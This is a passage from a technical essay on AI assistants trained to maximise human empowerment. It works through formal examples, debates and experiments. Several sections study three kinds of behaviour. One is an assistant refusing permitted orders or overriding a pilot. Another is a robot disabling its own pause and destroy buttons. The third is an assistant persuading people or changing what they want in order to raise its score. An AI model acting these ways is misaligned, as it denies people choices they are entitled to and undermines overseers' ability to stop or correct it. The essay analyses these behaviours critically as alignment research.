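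The finding also depends on the assistant refusing silently. If it explains its refusals and the explanations count as results, three steps give 64 trajectories, or 6 bits, which is more than either of the other assistants gives.

### Adding up influence step by step

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate all their scores from a single starting state. They mention in a footnote that an assistant in real use would add up its score over the states it visits, and that this can change how well a policy does. In the example with four orders, adding up the score this way can reverse the result.

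Suppose the designers calculate one-step capacity at every step and add up the results with a discount factor of 0.9. The refusing assistant gives the person log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, at every step, for a total of 1.585 / (1 − 0.9) = 15.85. The obedient assistant gives 2 bits at every step until the person gives the fatal order, and 0 bits after that. If all four orders are equally likely, the person has a 0.75 chance of keeping their influence at each step, so the obedient assistant's total is 2 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.75) = 6.15, which is now well below the refusing assistant's.

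This calculation needs something that the first one didn't, which is a forecast of what the person will do. With p for the chance that they give the fatal order at any step, and γ for the discount factor, the obedient assistant's total is

2 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

At a discount factor of 0.9, obedience is again the better option when p is below about 2.9%. If the four orders are equally likely, obedience is better when the discount factor is below about 0.51.

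| Discount factor | Chance of the fatal order at each step | Total if the assistant obeys | Total if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.20 | 3.17 |
| 0.9 | 25% | 6.15 | 15.85 |
| 0.9 | 2% | 16.95 | 15.85 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 67.11 | 158.50 |

With this way of scoring, looking further ahead makes the assistant more likely to refuse. At a discount factor of 0.99, it obeys only if p is below about 0.26%, and at 0.999 only if p is below about 0.026%. But if the assistant is certain that someone will never give the fatal order, it leaves the order available to them at any discount factor below 1.

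Whether Premise 4 is true therefore depends on how the designers score time and what the assistant expects the person to do. With a discount factor of 0.9 and four equally likely orders, the assistant here does not obey right away, contrary to Heitzig and Potham's view that discounting would make a capacity maximiser do so. They hypothesise, without formal analysis, that their own goal-based robot would make a similar calculation and provide the means of self-harm only if it believed the person would most probably not use them.

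An assistant scored on effective empowerment would be much stricter, because an order that the person rarely gives adds almost nothing to the score. If the other three orders are equally likely and the discount factor is 0.9, it obeys the fatal order only if the person gives it less often than about once in 22,000 steps.

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a simple capacity calculation treats the money as yours even though you have no way to find the sequence. The essay suggests counting only states that a person could realistically reach, which again requires a model of what the person is likely to do.

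### Refusing the orders people give most often

The same arithmetic applies to orders that do only slight damage. Suppose the fourth order is for an expensive meal, and each meal lowers the person's capacity by 0.01 bits at every later step, because they have less money for other things. At a discount factor of 0.9, the assistant allows the meal no matter how often the person asks. At 0.99, it refuses if they ask more than about 42% of the time, and at 0.999 if they ask more than about 4% of the time.

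A far-sighted assistant of this kind has the most reason to remove the options that people use most. Someone who loves eating out may therefore lose the right to order the meal, while someone who never eats out keeps it. This is hard to defend for dinner, but it may be reasonable for an order to wipe a hard drive, since a person likely to give that order by accident benefits from being unable to give it.

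The assistant can refuse without checking whether the person made a mistake. It would treat a slip and a considered decision the same way if they were equally likely and did equal damage to later influence. So this kind of refusal isn't the intent filter that, according to premise 5, is missing.

### Deciding after the order

Both calculations compare policies that the assistant chooses before the person speaks. Under the simpler method that Salge and Polani describe, an agent picks the action that leads to the state with the highest empowerment. An assistant that did this after hearing the fatal order would refuse, however rarely the person gives it, because obeying would leave them with no influence.

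The ability to give a fourth order was worth 0.42 bits at that step only because the assistant planned to carry the order out. Once the person has given the order, the assistant gains nothing by carrying it out.

This also affects harmless orders. After someone asks for tea, bringing tea and bringing coffee usually leave them with the same influence over what happens next, so an assistant that judges only the states ahead has no reason to prefer tea. Premises 2 to 4 need an assistant that scores its whole policy in advance and then keeps to it. A designer who uses the simpler method of judging only the states ahead may get a robot that clears obstacles out of people's way but has no particular reason to do what they ask.

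### Options that nobody can use

An assistant can also protect a person's options so well that the person never gets to use them. Suppose someone has a voucher they can exchange for any of 15 gifts or keep for another day. While they hold it, they have 16 possible results, or 4 bits. After they spend it, they have no choices left, or 0 bits.

An assistant that looks only at what follows each purchase will block it to keep the 4 bits. The next day it faces the same choice and blocks the purchase again, so the person appears to have 4 bits every day but never receives a gift.

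The calculation wrongly leaves out the assistant's own future refusals. If it included them, the voucher would be worth 0 bits, because none of the person's requests would make any difference. Allowing the purchases would then score higher than blocking them all. The definition of human empowerment does include the assistant's behaviour, so it offers some protection against this failure, but practical estimates often lose that protection. For example, in the estimate that Yang and colleagues used in their grids, the assistant moved at random.

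Even under the exact definition, an assistant can block some uses. In the example with four orders, the refusing assistant still lets the person choose among three results, but it can keep the fourth from them forever. By contrast, Heitzig and Potham's robot might delay carrying out an irreversible order, since the person can change their mind until it acts, but it would eventually obey because otherwise the person could never reach the goal behind the order.

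A short horizon can make an assistant obstructive too. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to increase the number of places that another agent, the leader, could reach. With a short planning horizon, the assistant blocked the leader from entering a tunnel, where there were few places to go. With a longer horizon, it stepped aside and let the leader reach a reward at the far end, although it had no information about the reward. Looking further ahead made this assistant less restrictive because the leader had somewhere to go, whereas the fatal order leaves no future options.

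### Salge and Polani's conjecture

Salge and Polani conjectured that even a robot that maximised only human empowerment would be obedient if it looked far enough ahead. In their view, people build robots mainly to extend their own options, and a robot that breaks down or stops responding leaves people with fewer options later.

Salge and Polani illustrated the idea with a robot that must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on Earth. Asimov's laws, read strictly, forbid the scratch. A robot that looks far ahead might accept it, because the surviving robots could go on to prevent many worse injuries. Salge and Polani thought such a calculation might be a natural way to weigh human, transfer and robot empowerment against one another, so designers would not have to choose the weights.

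The example with four orders gives the conjecture partial support. If the assistant adds up influence over many steps and thinks the person is likely enough to give the fatal order, its best policy is to carry out the first three orders and refuse the fourth. This policy closely resembles Asimov's Second Law, and no programmer has to write the exception for harmful orders. But the exception covers only harm that reduces the person's later influence, and it disappears if the assistant thinks the person is unlikely to give the order.

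A long horizon can also justify treatment that people would object to. Suppose someone would lose 0.1 bits of empowerment today from the scratch, but 0.02 bits every day from losing the robots. A robot would scratch them if it looked ten days ahead, but not if it looked only three. A robot with a long enough horizon could overrule an order for the same reason, if the order increased the person's empowerment a little now but reduced it by slightly more over the following year.

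Salge and Polani called the horizon the central free parameter in the calculation. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or keep someone from falling into a pit. It would need a far longer one to value restrictions whose benefits come later, such as environmental laws. They thought their method was best suited to preventing obstruction and harm with immediate consequences. Their simulations looked only a few steps ahead, so they don't test whether a longer horizon would make an assistant refuse.

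### Cannell's case for the long view

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, made a much bolder argument for long horizons in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. It relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue many of the same means, such as knowledge, health, wealth and influence. Cannell argued that the further ahead agents plan, the more similar their best plans become. An AI that increases your long-term influence would therefore help you whatever you value, even if your values later change.

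Cannell also thought that any advanced AI would need a way to estimate its own empowerment. Its builders could then make it altruistic by having it apply that method to people instead of itself. He compared the result to the golden rule, because the AI would do what you would want if you were selfish or planned far enough ahead.

Most people don't always plan far ahead. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, objected that an AI that maximised his long-term empowerment would aim for him to accumulate resources, never spend them, and prefer to live that way. He argued that people want fun for its own sake, and that the values that differ most from empowerment are the ones that determine whether a future is worth having.

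Byrnes illustrated the problem with an AI that spends Monday preparing for Tuesday. It could gather resources and give them to a person to use for the rest of their life, or it could brainwash that person into wanting more power, which would make them better at gathering resources. Byrnes did not see how the formula would distinguish the good case from the bad one.

The four orders show why an assistant might prefer to change what the person wants. At a discount factor of 0.9, refusing the fatal order scores 15.85, and obeying it scores 6.15 if all orders are equally likely. The assistant scores highest, at 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, if it obeys every order but first persuades the person never to give the fatal one. This could help someone whose order would ruin them, but the assistant has the same incentive to dissuade someone who wants to spend their savings on a long holiday.

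Cannell accepts some of this in the essay, and expects an AI to use "clever words" to steer people towards greater future empowerment and eventually to change parts of their minds, probably in their long-term interest. Cannell told Byrnes that an AI more capable than people would do better to create wealth itself than to brainwash someone into creating it. This is a reasonable answer about money, because the AI could replace whatever the person spent, but it doesn't cover irreversible choices.

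Cannell's main reply pointed to the word "almost" in the title. He thought empowerment could stand in for only the long-term part of what people want, and that an AI could learn the short-term part from people, which he expected to be much easier. Designers could also match the AI's discount factor to the person's, but he warned that discounting the future too heavily would undermine the convergence he relied on.

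Matching the discount factor can work in simple cases. At 0.9, the assistant allows the expensive meal every day and still refuses the fatal order from someone with a 25% chance of giving it. But this depends on the meal reducing the person's empowerment only slightly and the fatal order removing all of it. Some decisions fall between these extremes, such as taking a religious vow, which can matter a great deal to people and also close off much of their future.

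Cannell suggested another remedy in a later exchange with Byrnes. An AI could aim to maximise people's empowerment in a particular year, such as 2048, regardless of how they used it afterwards. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the specific problem he had raised. Until 2048, the AI would still have reason to block choices that would reduce people's empowerment in that year. After that, it would have no reason to interfere or to go on helping.

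### Choosing to have fewer options

Stephen Zhao, who had considered a research project on human empowerment, objected more generally that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences, even though it leaves them with fewer options. Tourists do this when they board a submarine, as do environmental protesters when they let someone tie them to a tree. Zhao also doubted that designers could find the right limit on how far ahead the AI looks, since it would be short-sighted if the limit were too near and would never let anyone spend money if it were too distant.

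As evidence, Zhao pointed to a test by Du and colleagues in which an assistant that gave too much weight to empowerment kept a spacecraft hovering when the pilot wanted to land. Cannell replied that the game was too short to show the effect of a long horizon. He argued that if fuel were limited and the pilot could live for years after landing, a safe landing would be the most empowering plan.

Cannell also thought that much apparent spending only converts one kind of influence into another. A submarine trip costs money but provides knowledge and a good story to tell friends. He conceded that an expensive meal eaten alone at home was an exception. The protesters are harder to explain this way. They may gain political influence, but they might protest even if they expected to lose.

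The most serious disagreement was about suicide. One participant in the discussion asked what an empowering AI would do if someone decided, after centuries of a full life, that they no longer wanted to live. Cannell accepted that an AI devoted solely to that person's empowerment would never want them to give up, and Zhao thought this was the clearest conflict between empowerment and what people want.

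Cannell argued that preventing suicide counts in favour of the approach. He imagined a happy man named Bob who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour. Bob would earlier have wanted someone to prevent this, and even while suicidal he would probably choose to have the tumour's effects removed if he could. Cannell thought most suicidal people would likewise rather end their suffering than die, and that any AI that fully understood human values would therefore intervene.

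This is a strong argument about Bob, but it depends on what Bob wanted and would want again. An AI that considers only a person's influence would give the same answer for a dying patient who refuses further treatment after careful thought, if that treatment would prolong the patient's ability to act. So Bob's case doesn't show that empowerment gives the right answer for the right reason.

Cannell defended milder paternalism with the example of a child and a staircase. A gate removes the option of going downstairs, but it protects the many options that a bad fall would destroy. He argued that the AI should judge this using its own understanding of the world, not the child's. A critic replied that the AI would also need a model of how people make mistakes, which the approach was supposed to avoid. Cannell disagreed, but the four orders support the critic. To justify the gate, the AI has to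 estimate how likely the child is to fall as well as how dangerous a fall would be, because a child who never went near the stairs would lose an option and gain no safety.

That estimate can be wrong, and the person may find it hard to correct. At a discount factor of 0.9, an assistant that puts the chance of the fatal order at 5% will refuse it even if the true chance is 1%. If the person insists, the assistant may take each new request as evidence that they are likely to give the order, which strengthens its reason to refuse. Cannell's essay argues that being able to correct an AI is useful only if the AI starts with the wrong objective. But the person would still need a way to correct the estimate here, even if the assistant had the objective its designers intended.

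## What assistants trained to empower people have done in experiments

Researchers have built and tested several assistants meant to empower people, and none has turned out to obey instructions too literally. This is limited evidence against the argument, because none of the assistants was trained to maximise capacity itself. Capacity is hard to compute, so each team used a substitute, and the substitutes reward different behaviour.

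### A copilot that overrides the pilot

Du and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2020. They added an estimate of human empowerment to an ordinary reward:

reward = reward for the task + c × estimate of the person's empowerment.

In the first experiment, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. To estimate the person's empowerment, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of events and took the logarithm of the number of different end states.

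When four blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid, the person reached their goal with the empowerment assistant in all 100 trials, in an average of 4.8 steps. An assistant that inferred the goal from a correct list of two candidates also always succeeded, and needed only 2.57 steps. But its success rate fell to 55% when the real goal wasn't on the list, and to 50% when the list included every square. The goal-inferring assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither made progress for the rest of the trial.

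The second task was the game Lunar Lander. Computing empowerment was too slow to do during play, so as a proxy Du and colleagues simulated ten random flights from the lander's current state and measured the variance of the final positions.

Variance measures how far apart the results are, not how many a person can choose between. Four end points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres give 2 bits and a variance of 1.25, while two end points 10 metres apart give only 1 bit but a variance of 25. Random gusts of wind would also raise the variance, although the pilot has no control over them. The proxy roughly stands in for the first term of H(S) − H(S | A) and leaves out the second. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it works only if noise is low and about the same everywhere.

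The bonus depended only on the lander's state, so it gave the copilot no extra reward for doing what the pilot signalled. The copilot could also replace a command that it judged much worse than the best one available. This rule, a kind of intent filter, came from earlier work on shared control, not from empowerment.

Du and colleagues first tested the copilot with simulated pilots that had different faults. The table gives the percentage of successful landings.

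| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without empowerment | Copilot with empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last command 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Gives a wrong command 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never fires the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The pilot that gives wrong commands is a simple test of how a copilot handles mistaken signals. A copilot that obeyed every command would land 11.6% of the time, the same rate as with no copilot. The copilot trained with empowerment landed much more often because it didn't always obey.

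Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot. They landed 33% of the time with empowerment in the reward and 17% without it. They also rated the empowerment copilot higher for leaving them enough control (4.7 compared with 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest the copilot steadied the lander and left them less control over the side thrusters.

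The best value of c, the weight on empowerment, was only 0.001. When c was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and produced the hovering that Zhao criticised. More weight on empowerment thus made this assistant less obedient, whereas the argument implies that a capacity maximiser would become more obedient. The proxy is probably the reason, since a hovering lander can still drift to many different places but a landed one can't, and the score has no separate term for the pilot's commands.

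### Rewarding the effects of what people actually do

The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* does give the assistant credit for its reactions. It trains neural networks to predict later states in two ways, with and without knowing the person's latest action. The networks learn by picking out the state that really followed from a batch of alternatives, a technique called contrastive learning. The difference between the two predictions gives the assistant's reward at each step:

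log [P(s⁺ | s, aₕ) / P(s⁺ | s)],

where s is the current state, aₕ the person's action and s⁺ the later state that followed. If knowing the action raises the probability of that state from 1/4 to 1, the reward is 2 bits. If the action makes no difference, the reward is 0. Averaged over what the person does, this is the effective empowerment defined earlier.

The assistant's behaviour helps determine what follows each of the person's actions, so premise 1 holds here. The assistant has a reason to respond to the person, but only to what the person actually does.

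The researchers tested the method in the same kind of grid as Du and colleagues. With two blocks, it eventually did as well as the older method but learned more slowly. With five or more, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

They also tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players played the person's role. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

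| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues' proxy | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait until the person put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. Following the person's lead makes their choice of pot matter more, as expected from premise 2. This helped because the person was cooking sensibly, but the assistant would have had the same incentive to follow if the person had chosen the wrong pot by mistake.

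The paper's theorem about effective empowerment and average reward is meant to explain why such an assistant helps. For a long enough horizon, it states that

√E ≤ (β / e) × J,

where E is effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward and β measures how consistently they choose better actions. The theorem assumes that people know how the assistant behaves, so they could compensate if it swapped tea and coffee. Even if the theorem is correct, it therefore doesn't show that an assistant will follow the ordinary meanings of words.

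The published proof also has a gap. One step shows that a choice can reveal at most (β / e)² about what the person wants, if each action's value is between 0 and 1. The next step multiplies this limit by the square of the person's average reward, which can only reduce it, without showing that the reduced limit still holds.

That step of the proof fails in a small example. Suppose someone has one of two equally likely goals, each of two actions achieves one of them, and β is 1. They choose the right action 73% of the time. Their choice reveals 0.111 units of information about their goal, using natural logarithms as the proof does, but the lower limit is 0.072. Some version of the theorem may still be true, but for now the game scores are better evidence that the method helps.

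### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

The most realistic test involves language models that help people write programs. These assistants often suggest a large block of code that contains one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. Language models can also help too much in other settings. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared when people and ordinary language models stepped in to help a student with brain teasers. The models intervened more often than people (0.94 versus 0.74) and much earlier (0.24 versus 0.74 on a measure of relative timing).

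Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the rest to the programmer. Their method, called Empower, has four steps:

1. Take a program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate how likely each token after the cut was, given the text before it. A token is a word or part of a word.
3. Add up −log₂ of these probabilities, and keep the longest stretch of text for which the total stays below a threshold, η.
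4. Train the assistant to write that stretch when it sees the text before the cut, and then stop.

Suppose a programmer has begun a loop, and the model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99, which together add 0.10 bits. It then gives each of the first two tokens inside the loop a probability of only 0.2, which adds 2.32 bits per token. With η at 0.32, the assistant learns to finish the opening line and stop, while with η at 4 it learns to write one more token.

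The model that estimates the probabilities is given only the code, not the problem the program is meant to solve. Anything that depends on the program's purpose is therefore likely to be hard to predict from the code, so the assistant tends to leave it to the programmer.

Ellis and colleagues describe this as training on human text, but their experiments used a language model in place of the human. They used 4,138 programming contest problems, each with one solution written by the model, and didn't remove solutions that failed.

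### Results with simulated and real programmers

In the simulated tests, a language model acted as the programmer on 554 new contest problems. It accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with untrained assistants, some limited to ten tokens, and with assistants trained on stretches of fixed or random length. They repeated the test with two different models as the programmer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

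| Assistant | Gemma as programmer: Empower | Best alternative | Llama as programmer: Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 24.9 | 17.4 |

Empower did best in all six comparisons, although one of the differences is only about as large as the statistical error. The first version of the paper gives an average improvement of 192% over assistants trained on ordinary stretches of text, but the averages in its tables are below 120%. The abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, omits the 192% figure.

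When Llama was the programmer, it accepted 54–60% of suggestions from the untrained assistants limited to ten tokens, compared with 32–49% of Empower's. But it solved fewer problems with the untrained assistants. Short suggestions are easy to accept, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that an assistant is useful.

Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study of two assistants. One was trained with Empower. The other was the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each person worked on one of two problems, such as simulating a player who walks across a grid containing lava, for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each assistant.

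| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower was statistically significant (p = 0.015). If people had no preference, a majority this large in its favour would occur about 1.5% of the time. The difference in relevance was not significant.

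The acceptance rate was 31% higher with Empower, but participants still turned down more than nine in ten of its suggestions. They also accepted fewer suggestions overall, about 17 each compared with 21, because it made fewer. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether participants solved the problem more often with it. Participants may have preferred it mainly because it interrupted them less, which is a benefit but not the same as having more influence.

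The assistant in this study also used a looser threshold than in the simulations. The simulations set η at 0.32, so each stretch of text in the training data had a probability of at least 80%. Participants in a pilot study preferred an η of 4, which allows stretches with a probability as low as one in 16. In a summary for the conference, Ellis and colleagues say the assistant was trained on text it "is confident every human would write", but this overstates how predictable the text was in the version people tried.

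User preferences can also be misleading evidence of empowerment. *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of real conversations with language models, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. In some of these conversations, the model wrote an entire personal message and the user appeared to send it unchanged. The coding study partly avoids this problem because it also recorded what people accepted and deleted.

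### Why likely behaviour changes the incentive

Empower takes over choices that have little influence, whereas according to the argument, an assistant trained to empower people would amplify every signal. The difference comes from how Ellis and colleagues measure influence. They use effective empowerment with a discount factor of 0, which is the mutual information between the next token a person writes and the text as it stands immediately afterwards. They point out that this can't exceed the token's entropy. Here the two are equal, because that text contains the token, so a person's influence at each point is how unpredictable their next token is.

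Suppose a short program has ten tokens. Eight are highly predictable, with 0.1 bits each, and two are real decisions, with 3 bits each. Someone who types the whole program has 6.8 bits of influence, or 0.68 bits per token. If the assistant writes the eight predictable tokens, the person types only the other two and has 6 bits of influence, or 3 bits per token. They lose 0.8 bits but avoid most of the typing, and they can spend the time they save on other decisions.

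Capacity, by contrast, does not depend on how obvious the next token is. If the person could type any of 1,000 tokens at each point, each point adds log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. An assistant that wrote eight of the ten tokens, with no chance for the person to reject them, would reduce the person's capacity from 99.7 bits to 19.9. An assistant that maximised capacity would therefore have no reason to treat routine code differently from an important decision, and would leave both to the person.

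Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe this gap in general terms, calling the difference between capacity and realised influence the capacity margin. A person pursuing one of N goals needs at most log₂ N bits of capacity, however much is available. Only an assistant that maximises capacity has an incentive to increase the margin.

Scoring an assistant on effective empowerment instead of capacity can reverse its choice. In the building with four rooms and seven useless switches, a person's capacity is 9 bits if the switches work and 3.70 bits if the doors work. But someone who only wants to enter a room has no reason to touch the switches, so their realised influence is 0 bits if the switches work and 2 bits if the doors work, and an assistant scored on effective empowerment would enable the doors. If the person couldn't enter any room and began flipping switches at random to pass the time, their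 realised influence could rise to 9 bits, and the assistant would choose the switches again.

The two measures were close in the random environments described earlier, which had no useless options like the switches: realised influence averaged about 85% of capacity. The gap is probably much larger in ordinary language, where there are an enormous number of things people could say but never do.

Empower also learns differently from a capacity maximiser. Ellis and colleagues used the empowerment formula only to choose which text the assistant should imitate. They never rewarded the assistant for how its suggestions affected anyone's later influence, so it had no chance to learn that reacting to more signals would raise a score.

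### Orders that the tests left out

None of these experiments included a harmful order or a user trying to misuse the assistant. The tasks were landing a spacecraft, walking across a grid, cooking and solving contest problems. Only Du and colleagues deliberately tested mistaken signals. Their simulated pilot made random errors, which the copilot could correct because it was also rewarded for landing safely.

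An assistant trained with Empower to suggest predictable code could still help write a harmful program. If someone has written half of a program that steals passwords, some of the remaining lines may be as easy to predict as those of any other program, and the assistant would then have the same reason to suggest them. It could also learn to repeat common mistakes, because they are predictable too.

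*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also mentions the danger that an assistant might obstruct a family who want a child, since parents have fewer options for holidays. The researchers didn't test the assistant with anyone who wanted to give up options.

More recent work addresses different questions. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures how much influence AI agents themselves have, not how much they give their users. Yang and colleagues trained assistants on a user's effective empowerment but studied side effects on bystanders.

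In most of these experiments, the person never told the assistant to do anything. The assistant worked out how to fit in with what the cook or programmer was doing. The lander's pilots did give commands, but only by choosing among six combinations of thrusters.

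## Ways to restore a filter: counting goals, inferring intent and adding rules

Designers have three main ways to put an intent filter back into an empowering assistant. They can score it on how many goals people could reach, have it work out what people want, or write rules for how it should treat orders. Counting goals helps most with mistakes, inferring intent helps most with careless orders, and rules are the most direct defence against misuse.

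### Counting the goals a person could reach

The most developed alternative to capacity is goal-attainment power, a measure of how reliably a person could reach each of many possible goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed one version and tested it in a small simulation. They published a revised version with more proofs in August 2026.

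In their model, a goal is a set of states that someone might want, such as all the states in which they have a cup of tea. The robot estimates how likely the person would be to reach each goal if they pursued it. With γ for the person's discount factor and s′ for the next state,

C(s) = 1 if s already satisfies the goal, and otherwise γ × the expected value of C(s′).

C is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, reduced a little for each step it takes. The person's power is

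I = log₂ Σ Cᶻ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent z (ζ in the paper) is greater than 1, which makes reliable success count for more. Heitzig and Potham favour a value of 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 0 bits.

With four drinks as the possible goals and no discounting, the measure separates cases that capacity treats as equal.

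| What happens when the person orders a drink | Capacity | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|
| They always get the drink they want | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| They name the wrong drink one time in ten and get what they name | 2 bits | 1.70 bits |
| They get a drink at random | 0 bits | −2 bits |
| They always get a wrong drink, by a fixed rule | 2 bits | No lower limit |

The last row assumes that they keep asking for the drink they want. Heitzig and Potham avoid negative totals by requiring every state to satisfy at least one possible goal. The table leaves out this requirement.

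The measure can also remove the reward for treating synonyms differently. In the example of the eight wordings, suppose the possible goals are a warmer room, a cooler room, open blinds and closed blinds. The literal-minded assistant and the one that follows the intention then both score 2 bits. If each of the eight exact results is a separate goal, the score depends on what the person knows. The literal-minded assistant gives 3 bits to someone who has learned the code, but only 1 bit to someone who picks between the two phrases at random, because that person gets the exact result they want half the time. The assistant that follows the intention still gives the person who picks at random 2 bits.

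### Sharing power among several people

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the total favours those with little power. In the example of the four meeting rooms, sharing them gives the manager and the colleague 1 bit each, so with ξ at 1 the total is 0. If the manager takes all four, the manager has 2 bits, the colleague has none and the total falls to −0.32. The robot therefore prefers to share the rooms even with an intern who would never complain.

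This protection has limits. At ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who has 1 bit can make up for taking away someone's last bit, but gains to two such people can if each rises above 2 bits. At ξ = 3, no gains to seven or fewer such people would be enough.

The formula also favours people with little power, whether or not they are in the right. In the earlier example, an unlocked door gave a burglar 2 bits and took 1 from the householder. If both start with 2 bits, an unlocked door lowers the total from 1 to 0.83, so the robot locks it. If the burglar starts with 1 bit and the householder with 3, an unlocked door raises the total from 0.68 to 1.42, so the robot leaves it unlocked.

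Heitzig and Potham then add up power over time in a way that favours steady power over a surplus followed by a shortage. The robot picks actions at random, giving higher probability to those with higher long-term totals. An action that scores one bit higher than another is 2^β times as likely, where β sets how strictly the robot maximises. At β = 5, the value in their 2025 experiment, it is 32 times as likely. This soft maximisation is a precaution in case the measure misses something important about power. It also means that a robot choosing between those two actions would take the worse one about 3% of the time.

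In that 2025 experiment, a locked door separated a simulated person from the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was, so it counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment doesn't show that counting goals makes a robot take orders less literally, because the person never gave an order and opening the door would also raise capacity.

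### Menus, confirmations and promises

The evidence on orders comes from small mathematical models. One of them concerns how many options a robot should offer. A capacity maximiser would offer as many as possible, but real people choose badly from long menus. If β now stands for how consistently the person picks what they want, Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of options is about

(e^β − 1) / (z − 1).

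With β and z both at 2, the best menu has six options, and the person picks the one they want about 60% of the time. With 100 options, they would pick it only 7% of the time. Their goal-attainment power would fall from 1.09 bits to −1.05, while the capacity would rise from 2.58 bits to 6.64.

A second model concerns confirmation. A person wants A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time they speak. The robot promises to act once it has heard the same answer k times in a row, meaning the order plus k − 1 confirmations. If the answers differ, they start again. The chance of getting the right result, discounted for delay, is

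C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏq),

where q is the probability that the k answers are not all the same. The table uses a discount factor of 0.99 for the person. The robot considers only the person's power at the start.

| Error rate | Obeys at once | One confirmation | Two confirmations | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.970 | Obey at once |
| 10% | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.958 | One confirmation |
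| 30% | 0.693 | 0.816 | 0.856 | Two confirmations |
| 48% | 0.515 | 0.519 | 0.499 | One confirmation |

Heitzig and Potham report that with an error rate of 10%, the robot acts after the order and one confirmation. As the error rate rises, the best number of confirmations first increases, then falls when people make so many mistakes that they often fail to confirm a correct order. A capacity maximiser has no reason to ask for confirmation, because ε doesn't appear in its score.

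However, the formula depends only on the error rate and the person's patience, so it gives the same number of confirmations for making a cup of tea as for wiping a hard drive. Heitzig and Potham's informal argument for delaying irreversible orders would distinguish between these orders, but the robot would still obey eventually. In the model, the score falls towards zero as k grows, so never acting is the worst choice.

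The promise is essential in this model because, without it, a robot with no beliefs about the person's actual goal has no reason to bring tea when asked for it. The same is true of a capacity maximiser that decides only after hearing the order. If the robot promises before the order to match each drink to its name, the person can get any of the four drinks by asking for it. The proof that such commitments help requires them to be binding.

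In the 2025 version, the robot assumes that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham adopted this assumption to encourage promises, not because it is realistic. If the robot has only a few buttons to label, it would group similar goals and give each button the behaviour that best serves one group.

### Buttons that stop the robot

An assistant that can refuse or delay orders might also refuse to stop. Heitzig and Potham analysed a robot that controls whether its own pause and destroy buttons work. A working pause button gives the person one more bit, because they can choose whether to press it. But if the person has d fewer bits without the robot's help, they lose d bits during each pause.

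They conclude that the robot will usually leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button, because destruction would make the loss permanent. In an example with d = 10, the robot allows pausing if it expects the person to pause it in fewer than about one step in 11.

The proof overstates how much pausing the robot would tolerate. The paper's formula for long-term power contains the exponential 2^(−ηP), where η sets how strongly the robot avoids periods of low power, but the proof uses a power of the number of bits instead. Under the paper's definition, with ξ and η at 1, a robot that adds ten bits would disable the pause button if it expected people to use it more than about once in 1,000 steps. For a robot that adds three bits, the limit is about one step in seven, so robots that believe they are more useful tolerate less pausing.

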